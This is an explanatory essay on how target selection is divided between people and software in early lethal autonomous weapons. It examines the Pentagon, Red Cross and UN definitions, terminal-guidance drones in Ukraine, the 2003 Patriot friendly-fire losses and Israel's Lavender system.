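# Who Chooses the Target in Early Lethal Autonomous Weapons

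## What it means for a weapon to select a target

A lethal autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has switched it on, can find and attack a target that no one has chosen or confirmed. Such weapons are older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states later adopted it. Once switched on, it searches for, tracks and fires at targets without input from the crew. Armed forces have used Phalanx and similar weapons mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Sari (2026) expects machine learning to change that, because it lets weapons recognise a wider range of targets in busier surroundings.

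Most definitions of these weapons depend on the verb "select", but Sari points out that there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. A soldier who aims a rifle at a man in a trench selects the target entirely himself. When software does part of the work, who selects the target depends on how finely one divides the attack into steps.

### The choices inside one attack

Suppose an army wants to attack enemy supply trucks with a drone that carries explosives and destroys itself on impact. Someone has to decide the purpose of the attack, such as keeping ammunition from reaching a front line. Someone also has to decide the target class, which is the kind of object the weapon may attack (here, trucks), and the search area, which is the place and period within which it may look for them. The remaining decisions are which truck to attack, when to attack it, and, until the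 drone hits, whether to abort, for example because an ambulance has pulled up alongside.

Armed forces already divide these choices among many people, in steps that each narrow the set of possible targets. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), NATO's procedure begins with political guidance on which sets of targets may be attacked. Staff then find candidates, gather information on each, check the intelligence and confirm that the object is a lawful target. Just before the attack, the people carrying it out must verify that the object in front of them is the one the staff approved.

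Two more choices are easy to overlook because people make them before launch. Someone builds the target profile that the software compares with its sensor data, and someone sets how close the match must be. With a looser setting, the drone will strike more trucks, but also more things that only look like trucks.

Even a weapon that finds its own targets does only the later part of the selecting. Sari describes two senses of "selection". The broad sense includes both a person's choice of a target class and the machine's discovery of a member of that class, so no weapon does all of it. In the narrow sense, selection means only picking the particular object, which software can do alone, but this leaves out everything that people contributed.

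The narrow reading is more useful for describing a given strike. Under that reading, a truck is a machine-selected target if software picked that truck and no human chose or confirmed it, even if a commander had carefully decided beforehand to target trucks. Whether this counts as a decision by the machine is a separate dispute.

### The American, Red Cross and UN definitions

The American definitions come from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The 2012 edition used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new edition dropped the word "human", but also that its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

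An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a subtype of autonomous weapon that can attack without human input but lets people stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire, and provide terminal guidance, which means steering the weapon through the last part of its flight to a target already chosen. The weapon stays semi-autonomous as long as a person decides which targets to attack.

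The broadest target an operator can select is a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. The Pentagon's glossary explicitly excludes general classes and particular models of tank, although Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats the exclusion of broad classes such as "any armored vehicle" as something the Pentagon's examples only suggest. The article also describes a harder case that the glossary's wording does not settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for tanks one by one, it is unclear whether an operator has selected those tanks.

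In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States said that officials wrote its definition after surveying American practice, with Phalanx and the Aegis ship-defence system in mind. They based it on what people rely on the machine to do. The sophistication of the software does not matter, just as it makes no difference under the law of war whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel.

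The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. The 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. This change matters because "determination" sounds like a judgement, while "identification" sounds like something a camera and a matching program could do.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, and it explains how they do so. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when sensor readings of heat, shape, movement or radio signals fit a generalised "target profile". The person therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where.

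By this test, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon. Guns like Phalanx also qualify, as do certain loitering munitions, which are armed drones that can wait in the air for a target. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines. The ICRC excludes weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigating or in locking on to a pre-defined target, as well as decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people to approve.

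The newest definition is the UN's. On 4 September 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) that characterises lethal autonomous weapons in paragraph 25. The text, which appears in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers weapons and other components "operating together" that are "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The result must be loss of life. Neither of the other definitions requires this, and the Pentagon's directive extends to non-lethal force. The UN definition is not binding law; in November states agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

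The words "capable of" matter because, read literally, they cover a weapon that could pick its own targets even while a pilot steers it by hand. EJIL: Talk! raises a further problem with networks. One sensor may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may check it, and a third unit may fire, and the units involved can change from one attack to the next. Equipment that is not a weapon might then count as part of one because it could feed into the targeting. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery when the battery can fire without the data. The group's chair maintained that the new wording, "operating together", means the same. The article doubts this, with reason, since the new wording is on its face a looser condition.

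"Without intervention" needs a starting point, because every weapon involves some human act, even if only flicking a switch. The ICRC counts only human acts after activation. According to the Lieber Institute article, the UN group's June 2026 draft also made clear that a weapon can still fall under the formula when people have fixed the set of possible targets or their characteristics. Approving a particular truck is therefore an intervention, but setting the weapon to look for trucks is not. At least under the Pentagon's wording, a supervisor who watches and could stop the attack but does nothing has not intervened, so a supervised weapon still counts as autonomous.

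### In, on and out of the loop

Much public discussion skips the definitions and speaks of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, meaning the cycle from finding a target to attacking it. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), "out of the loop" is another name for the Pentagon's autonomous category. That category includes operator-supervised weapons, so the crew of the same gun can be "on" the loop by the first usage and "out of" it by the second. Outlook India (2026) notes that the labels are not agreed legal classifications.

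They also don't specify which choice the human is in the loop for. An operator who locks a drone onto a truck is in the loop when picking the truck, but may be out of it for the last seconds of flight. Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee that the operator thinks about the decision. The United States conceded in its submission that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises "little, if any" judgement over the use of force. A supervisor on the loop can intervene only with a working link and enough time to use it.

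### What a weapon can do and how people use it

A weapon that can operate autonomously may not be used that way. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must still make the final call to engage or abort. If that account is right, the Altius works as a semi-autonomous weapon in practice. The evidence is a manufacturer's description, which is weaker than a record of actual missions.

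The Department of Defense counts some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, although their seekers find the target only after launch. They qualify because crews follow launch procedures that make the chosen target likely to be the only one in view when the seeker switches on. If a crew fired the same missile into an area without first choosing a target, the missile would attack whatever its seeker found. The missile would then be selecting the target, even though its hardware had not changed.

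The directive partly allows for this. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for the approval procedure, but one that the military intends to use only semi-autonomously does not. A brochure or wreckage can show what a weapon was able to do, but to learn who picked the target, an investigator also needs to know which mode the crew chose and what instructions they gave.

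### One drone, four ways to attack a truck

The same drone can fall into either category under each distinction drawn so far. In all four cases below, a person chooses the purpose, the target class and the search area.

| | Flown by hand | Locked onto a chosen truck | Proposes trucks for approval | Sent to find any truck in a square kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the truck | Operator | Operator | Software proposes, operator approves | Software |
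| Who times the attack | Operator | Operator starts it, software completes it | Operator starts it, software completes it | Software |
| Who can abort | Operator, until impact | Operator, while the link holds | Operator, while the link holds | Nobody, unless someone is watching over a working link |
| Pentagon category | None: a manually guided munition | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |

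The last human choice is the last point at which a person decides something that affects what the weapon hits. When an operator flies a drone by hand, watching the video from its camera, that choice is the final movement of the controls, an instant before impact. If an ambulance appears, the operator can steer away.

With a lock, the operator marks one truck on the screen and the software follows it. The last human choice is to mark that truck or, if the link survives and the operator keeps watching, to let the attack continue. The software may still lose the truck and hit something else, but that would be a failure to strike the selected target, since the drone was not tasked with choosing a new one.

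In the third arrangement, the software scans the video, draws boxes around vehicles that look like trucks and shows them to the operator. The last human choice is normally to approve one box. Because a person has confirmed the particular truck, the machine did not select the target. The software still affects the outcome, since the operator may never consider a truck that it failed to detect.

A drone sent to search a square kilometre attacks the first truck that fits its profile. The last human choice is the launch, with the target class, the area and a time limit already set. No one has picked that particular truck, and at launch no one may know whether there is a truck in the area. Trucks are an awkward target class because many of them are civilian. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers but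 returns to civilian use before the strike, with its shape unchanged. If someone watches the search and can call it off, the weapon becomes an operator-supervised one, and the last human choice moves to the last moment when that person had a real chance to stop the attack but let it continue.

Real attacks do not always fit one column. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, the Times concluded that operators had directed the drone to the station and that software had then picked the object to hit, apparently propane tanks. Which of these arrangements, or which mixture of them, do early autonomous weapons use?

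## A person picks the target and the drone completes the attack

Both armies in the war in Ukraine are experimenting with AI in several drone models. But until August 2026, according to the news site Meduza (2026), they had used machine vision at scale only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target.

The reporter C. J. Chivers visited Ukrainian units and manufacturers over 18 months for The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025). He found that drones under full human control were still far more abundant than drones that can guide themselves to a chosen target, and caused most battlefield wounds. But guided drones are also numerous. One Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 guidance modules by the end of 2025.

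### From the video screen to the strike

Chivers describes one such attack. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. Russian jammers, which drown out the radio link between pilot and drone, had already stopped two ordinary drones. For the third attempt, a pilot with the call sign Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive.

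Lipa pointed the Bumblebee's camera at one side of a building. His navigator checked the picture against a digital map and agreed it was the target. Lipa then flipped a switch and the drone dived by itself. It lost the radio link on the way down, but the software kept correcting its heading and speed until the drone exploded against an outer wall. Another drone filmed the hit. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed any soldiers.

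NORDA's module works much the same way. In a test that Chivers watched, a pilot flew an unarmed drone until a black car appeared in his goggles, moved a square cursor over the car and selected "pixel lock". He then took his hands off the controls. The drone dived at the moving car, and the pilot took back control just before impact. They repeated this for half an hour, and the driver never escaped the drone by turning.

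After the handover, the software has to keep finding the marked object in each new video image and fly the drone towards it, neither of which requires information about why the operator chose it. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian manufacturer, uses a separate algorithm for each job and a neural network to continually redraw the target's outline, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

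While the radio link works, operators of some systems can adjust the path slightly or take back control, as NORDA's pilot did. Once the link fails, the operator can't move the aim, call off the attack or check that the drone is still following the right object.

The link can also fail without jamming. The Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone from the same Schmidt venture, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that a steep dive or sharp manoeuvre can make the antenna lose the satellites. The Hornet is therefore liable to lose contact with its operator during the dive, when an abort would matter most.

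Some evidence for the lock does not come from the manufacturers. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, in which the drone locks on and continues after losing its signal.

The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, also shares this arrangement with Ukrainian designs. Operators flew its earlier versions for most of the mission. According to Just Security, they had to give up control only at the final dive, although the guidance could pursue a selected target if the link failed sooner.

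### The uncontrolled interval

The uncontrolled interval is the time between the operator's last chance to intervene and the impact. In the worst case, the link fails the moment the operator hands control to the drone, and the interval is the remaining distance divided by the drone's speed. A drone 1 km from its target, flying at 25 metres a second, takes 40 seconds to reach it. In that time a person on foot can walk about 60 metres, enough to come out of a house and reach a parked truck, and a car at 50 km/h can travel more than half a kilometre.

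The possible time between handover and impact has grown as the software has improved. NORDA's early modules could take over 400 metres from the target, which is 16 seconds of flight at 25 metres per second. By summer 2025, its fifth software version could take over at 2,000 metres, or 80 seconds. A pilot who can hand over earlier has a better chance of beating the jammers, but more time passes between the decision to attack and the impact.

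If the target moves, the flight time depends on the closing speed. The same drone gains only 10 metres a second on a truck driving away at 15 metres a second, so it needs 100 seconds to close a one-kilometre gap. If the truck is driving towards it at the same speed, the drone needs 25 seconds.

Many real intervals are probably shorter. CSIS describes portable jammers that protect an area of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. If such a jammer is the only one nearby, the operator may keep the link until the drone enters the protected area, which leaves 8 to 12 seconds of flight. The Hornet's cameras pick up a target at 300 to 500 metres on average, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, gives the drone's cruise speed as 62 miles an hour, so it would cover that distance in 11 to 18 seconds.

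Even a working link doesn't eliminate the interval. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds on small attack drones. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 50 to 75 metres in that time, so a pilot who reacts to a child running into view may be too late.

### How often guided drones hit

Published figures show a large gain from terminal guidance, but they all come from people who use or sell the drones.

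| How the drone attacks | Reported success | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Most small, cheap drones, flown by hand | 10–15% of missions | Front-line operators, in interviews with CSIS |
| Flown by hand by highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | The same operators |
| With software guiding the final approach | 70–80% | Ukrainian military and company sources, in interviews with CSIS |
| Bumblebee with terminal guidance | Over 70% direct hits | The maker's sales pamphlet, as reported by DroneXL |

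CSIS describes the difference as a three- to fourfold improvement, from 10–20% to 70–80%. That is correct only if the starting point is 20%; from 10%, the improvement would be seven- to eightfold. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the improvement is between 1.4- and 2.7-fold. Guidance therefore seems to help most where pilots are inexperienced, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in less than a day.

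None of these figures comes from a published trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without guidance. Units may also save guided drones for targets suited to guidance. The agreement among CSIS's sources is some evidence that the gain is real, but it doesn't establish how large the gain is.

A captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade and other technicians told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Guidance can still raise the mission success rate, because that rate counts drones lost to jamming before they arrive, and guidance prevents many of those losses. Accuracy concerns where the drone strikes once it gets there. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that guided drones hit within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that they will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

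The Bumblebee's combat record has the same weakness. By spring 2025 it had flown more than 1,000 combat flights, according to its maker's pamphlet, and pilots told Chivers that they had flown thousands more since. These figures don't show how many of the flights hit their targets. Even a hit doesn't always stop the target. In April 2025, according to DroneXL, a Russian armoured vehicle kept driving after one Bumblebee hit it, until a second one immobilised it.

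### Operation Spiderweb

The best-known attack with this kind of drone is also one of the hardest to classify. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used small drones to attack Russian airbases, mainly to destroy long-range bombers. According to official Ukrainian statements, trucks had carried 117 drones near the bases in wooden containers whose roofs opened by remote control.

The accounts differ on what happened next. In the one that gives people the largest role, which the Ukrainian news agency UNN relayed from the Wall Street Journal, pilots in Kyiv guided the drones directly to the aircraft over the mobile phone network. President Zelensky also emphasised the individual pilots. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the released control footage shows software that can fly preset routes, and concludes that operators probably took manual control once the drones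 had reached the bases.

Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* quotes an SBU statement describing a mixture of AI and "manual operator intervention". The SBU said some drones lost their signal and continued "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". Their warheads then went off automatically on contact with a "specifically designated target".

Other accounts describe a larger role for the software. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that the planners had used old Russian aircraft in museums as training data, so that the drones would hit the planes' weak spots. Just Security writes that operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but that each drone could also "identify and prioritize targets" with its onboard vision.

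Navigating, choosing an aim point and selecting a target are different tasks. A drone that follows a preset route after losing its signal is navigating. If a pilot marks a bomber and the software finds its weak spot, the software chooses only the aim point, because the pilot has already chosen the target. But if a pilot marked a row of bombers and the software chose which one to hit, that bomber was a machine-selected target in the narrow sense. The Pentagon might still call the weapon semi-autonomous, on the grounds that the row was a "specific target group".

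The SBU's phrase "specifically designated" suggests that people had chosen the individual aircraft, but it doesn't show who chose them or when. To find out, an investigator would need a record of each flight showing when the link failed and what the operator had marked by then.

The results are also disputed, which is a reason for caution about the rest of the SBU's account. Ukraine claimed the drones struck 41 aircraft. Janes, using satellite images and video, could confirm 12 destroyed and two damaged, with eight more possibly damaged.

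### What can go wrong after the handover

Terminal guidance is easier against parked bombers, which are large, distinctive and stationary, than against a truck on a road. The tracking software looks for the part of each new image that best matches the object it was following. If the truck passes behind trees or close to a similar truck, the best match may be something else, and the drone will follow that instead.

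NORDA's test did not probe this weakness much. Chivers notes that the car was alone and moving slowly in daylight, and that the drone never lost sight of it. In combat there are parked cars, traffic and power lines. Some drones combine tracking with target recognition, which CSIS says is confused by conditions including decoys, fog and dense city streets. Militarnyi mentions reports that Hornets missed their targets because the automatic lock had failed to account for small obstacles. A jump to the wrong vehicle would be harder to document than a miss, because the operator may have lost the video feed by then and the explosion destroys the camera, so often only a second drone could record it.

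A drone can still kill the wrong people when its target lock works perfectly. Lipa marked a building because he had reason to think a Russian drone team was inside. If the team had left during the dive and villagers had taken shelter there, the building would have looked the same on camera and the drone would have hit it just as reliably.

Surrender raises a similar difficulty. The law of war forbids attacking a soldier who has clearly surrendered. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who had seen only drones on the battlefield and met Ukrainian soldiers only when he gave himself up. A soldier in his position may have nothing but a drone to surrender to. Raised hands might save him if a pilot is watching, but nobody will see them if the drone has already locked on and lost its link.

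A manufacturer could make the drone break off its attack whenever the link fails, but armies buy the drone to work in those conditions. More plausible precautions, taken before the handover, are to mark the target from closer in or to refuse to lock onto anything near civilians. Both would give the attacker fewer chances to hit.

None of the published hit rates separates strikes on the intended target from strikes on the wrong one, so they can't show whether terminal guidance makes attacks safer for civilians. It could, because a hand-flown drone that loses its link crashes wherever it happens to be, with its explosives on board. But a drone that completes more attacks also completes more attacks on the wrong target.

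### Where the description as a tool weakens

In the ordinary case, the drone is still a tool. Lipa chose one building, and the software flew the drone into it. The Institute for the Study of War lists terminal guidance and target locking among the specific, predictable tasks for which machine learning is relatively easy to use. An artillery shell can also fly for tens of seconds without anyone being able to recall it, and few people would say that the shell decided anything. Unlike a shell, which falls on a place, the drone follows an object. It can therefore hit a truck that moves, but if the software confuses that truck with another, the tool has failed rather than made a decision of its own.

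It is less accurate to say that a person picks the target when the software corrects the operator's choice. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said his guidance system had learned to recognise things like cars and motorcycles. If he sets a mark two to three kilometres from a car, he said, the system "will already adjust to it". This only makes his aim more precise when there is one car on the road, but if two cars are side by side, the software may choose which one the drone hits, and Mex will find out only if he is still connected to the drone.

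Software can also influence the operator's choice of target. The Bumblebee's engineers told Ukrainians that a human must designate each target, according to DroneXL, but the maker's pamphlet advertises software that highlights soldiers and vehicles before the pilot has noticed them.

The largest doubt concerns drones that could attack without an operator. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps, which sends Hornets and similar drones against Russian supply trucks, said in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that the AI can recognise a type of target and attack it on its own. The corps' policy is that only the operator decides, but the officer also said that a person "usually" makes the final decision.

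How closely units keep to that policy matters because there are now so many of these drones. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in about three months and that most of the strikes used AI "guidance and targeting". The source did not explain what "targeting" covered. It may mean only that the software followed trucks that operators had marked. Zhluktenko's account supports that reading, since he said all the systems now in the field keep a human substantially involved, especially in choosing the target. But he serves in the Ukrainian forces, and outsiders have little means of checking what he says. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* concedes that the precise role of the Hornet's AI is very difficult to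 know.

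## The machine proposes or acts first and a person approves or stops it

Lipa had already chosen his building when he handed the Bumblebee over to its software. In other weapons, the software finds the target first, and a person's job is to check it. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it holds its fire until someone approves the attack, and operator-supervised if it fires unless someone stops it in time.

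If an operator does nothing because they are confused or busy with another screen, a weapon that needs approval will not attack, but one that attacks unless vetoed will. An air-defence crew that doesn't respond in time may therefore let a missile through under approval, or shoot down an airliner under a veto.

If the software labels an airliner as a missile and the operator believes it, the attack will go ahead whether the system needs the operator's approval or fires unless the operator stops it. The choice between approval and veto only matters if operators sometimes disagree with the software.

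The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system has two engagement modes, which Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

### How much time the operator has

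Suppose a radar first detects an incoming object 6 km away, flying at 300 metres a second. The object will arrive in 20 seconds. If the defenders need to hit it at least 1.5 km away, so that the debris falls short, they have 15 seconds. An interceptor that averages 600 metres a second needs 2.5 of those seconds to cover the 1.5 km. If the radar and its software take another 4 seconds to establish a track and classify the object, the operator has 8.5 seconds to decide.

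In that time, an operator can read a label on a screen and press a button, but probably can't call another unit to ask whether a friendly aircraft is in the area. If four such objects arrive together and one operator takes them in turn, the operator has about two seconds for each.

The main argument for a veto in air defence is that an operator who insisted on checking each missile in a large ballistic missile salvo would be overwhelmed. Hawley, who is very critical of how the Army used Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that crews need something like it against such a salvo. He also thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably, because they must suddenly exercise judgement after long periods in which nothing happens.

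### The Patriot losses of 2003

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where it may also detect friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using the automatic mode. Crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army came away too confident in it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

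During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and then an American F-18, killing three aircrew. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The symbol on the battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them.

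The battery crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft with an identification system that sends a coded signal and waits for a coded reply. No reply came, probably because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's equipment without warning the aircrew. The battery crew could not try the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They fired, in compliance with their rules for self-defence. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

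The British summary lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. Hawley blames both losses on the Army's reliance on automatic operation, but according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. If so, having a person make the final choice did not prevent the loss of the Tornado.

An earlier human choice also contributed. The battery's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, would have been better. As in the truck example, something that was not a valid target matched the target profile.

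After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. People had previously been able only to veto a launch, and now they had a kind of approval over it. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track that Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, and one of them fired at once. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, and its seeker picked up the F-18 instead.

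An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The officer had in effect approved an attack without realising it, which the "second look" procedure was supposed to prevent.

The official British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, likewise found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and that the operating procedure was "largely automatic". The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, where in 30 days Patriot faced nine enemy missiles among about 41,000 coalition flights.

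Software can look very reliable and still be a bad guide to when to fire. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. That rate is only approximate, because many of the flights may never have come near a Patriot radar. Hawley counts only eleven Patriot engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, so Patriot was wrong in almost one engagement in five. An operator needs this second rate when a missile symbol appears.

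Trust was one cause among several. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence units shared too little information. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) cites an Army briefing in which officials conceded that Patriot officers had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. Hawley adds that the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews after 1991. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever mode it is set to.

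The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that the Army Research Laboratory had recommended something similar, along with more expert crews. The Air Force's immediate response was to take away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can. The Army later taught trainees how to question the software's classifications, but Hawley reported that, as of 2017, similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not go as planned.

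More human control is not always safer. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### Interceptors that hunt drones

The same choice now arises with the small interceptors that Ukraine is developing against Russian attack drones. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, is working on automatic interception of Shaheds, the long-range drones used in these attacks. According to Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Ukrainian rules still require a person to confirm the attack at the final stage. When journalists asked Kokhanovskyi whether such systems might one day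 work without that step, he said he would like that very much.

Speed is a weaker reason for a veto with propeller-driven drones than with missiles. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes two minutes to cover 6 km, which gives one operator time to look at it properly, perhaps through the interceptor's own camera as it closes in. But if thirty drones arrive in the same two minutes, an operator who has to confirm each one gets four seconds per drone, less than in the missile example.

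More operators would help, as long as each has a working link to an interceptor. Keeping friendly aircraft away would also reduce the operators' load. After the Patriot losses, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. If commanders can reliably close an area to friendly aircraft, the operator has fewer mistakes to catch, and relying on a veto is easier to justify. But these arrangements depend on people and can fail. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for its return when it was hit.

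### Drones that wait for consent

Crews attacking ground targets often have more time to decide, because a target such as a parked truck poses no immediate threat to them. Human approval is therefore easier to keep, even in weapons that could attack without it. Operators of Anduril's Altius drones, for example, must reportedly consent to each attack. According to Just Security, drones connected to Lattice, Anduril's AI platform, can recognise and track targets and coordinate a hunt as a group before an operator consents. The company advertises teams of cheap autonomous systems under "a single human operator".

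That arrangement could leave the operator little time to review each target. If ten drones each propose one target a minute, their operator has six seconds for each proposal, less than in the 8.5-second missile example. The drones would still count as semi-autonomous because a person approved every attack.

The approval step is also easy to remove. Just Security attributes it to system design and standard procedure, so an army might need little more than new software settings and new orders to switch from approval to a veto. No published account shows how often Altius operators refuse a proposed target or how long they take to decide.

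### Lavender and the twenty seconds

The best-known dispute over approval concerns Lavender, a decision-support system that the Israeli military used to help identify suspected Hamas members in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to an opinion column on Formosa Deportiva that strongly criticises the practice, Lavender looked for phone-use patterns that the military associated with Hamas operatives. Intelligence officers approved the results and passed them to those who launched the attacks. A separate system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the suspects to their homes, so strikes often killed their families as well.

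One intelligence officer quoted in the column described spending 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day. The officer reported having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". An officer could read a short summary in 20 seconds but could hardly examine the phone records behind it.

The main public account of Lavender is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, reports Israel's reply. The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said its systems aid human analysts rather than replace them, and it called the published figures "baseless in fact".

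Kahn and colleagues side partly with Israel. Citing a Washington Post report from December 2024, they think the early claims that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. They read Lavender's use as reflecting the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. This reading may be right without ruling out the officer's account. If commanders had already decided how strong the evidence against a person must be, officers at the screen may have had little left to decide and so could work quickly. In that case, the important human choice was the threshold, which commanders set without a particular person in mind.

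The error rate is also uncertain. The columnist writes that the Israeli military conceded that about 10% of the people on the list were not in Hamas's military wing, which is hard to reconcile with Israel's rejection of the published figures. If the 10% figure were right, an officer who approved 36 targets a day without catching any errors would wrongly approve three or four of them.

One Israeli soldier defended the reliance on software by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." An angry reviewer can indeed make a target list worse. But people who had been through the same attack decided what evidence was enough and how many civilian deaths to accept. Lavender applied those decisions consistently, which helps only if the decisions were good.

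Formally, Lavender's targets were not machine-selected, because an officer confirmed each one. If officers spent 20 seconds on each name, as reported, that classification is a poor guide to how the names were actually chosen.

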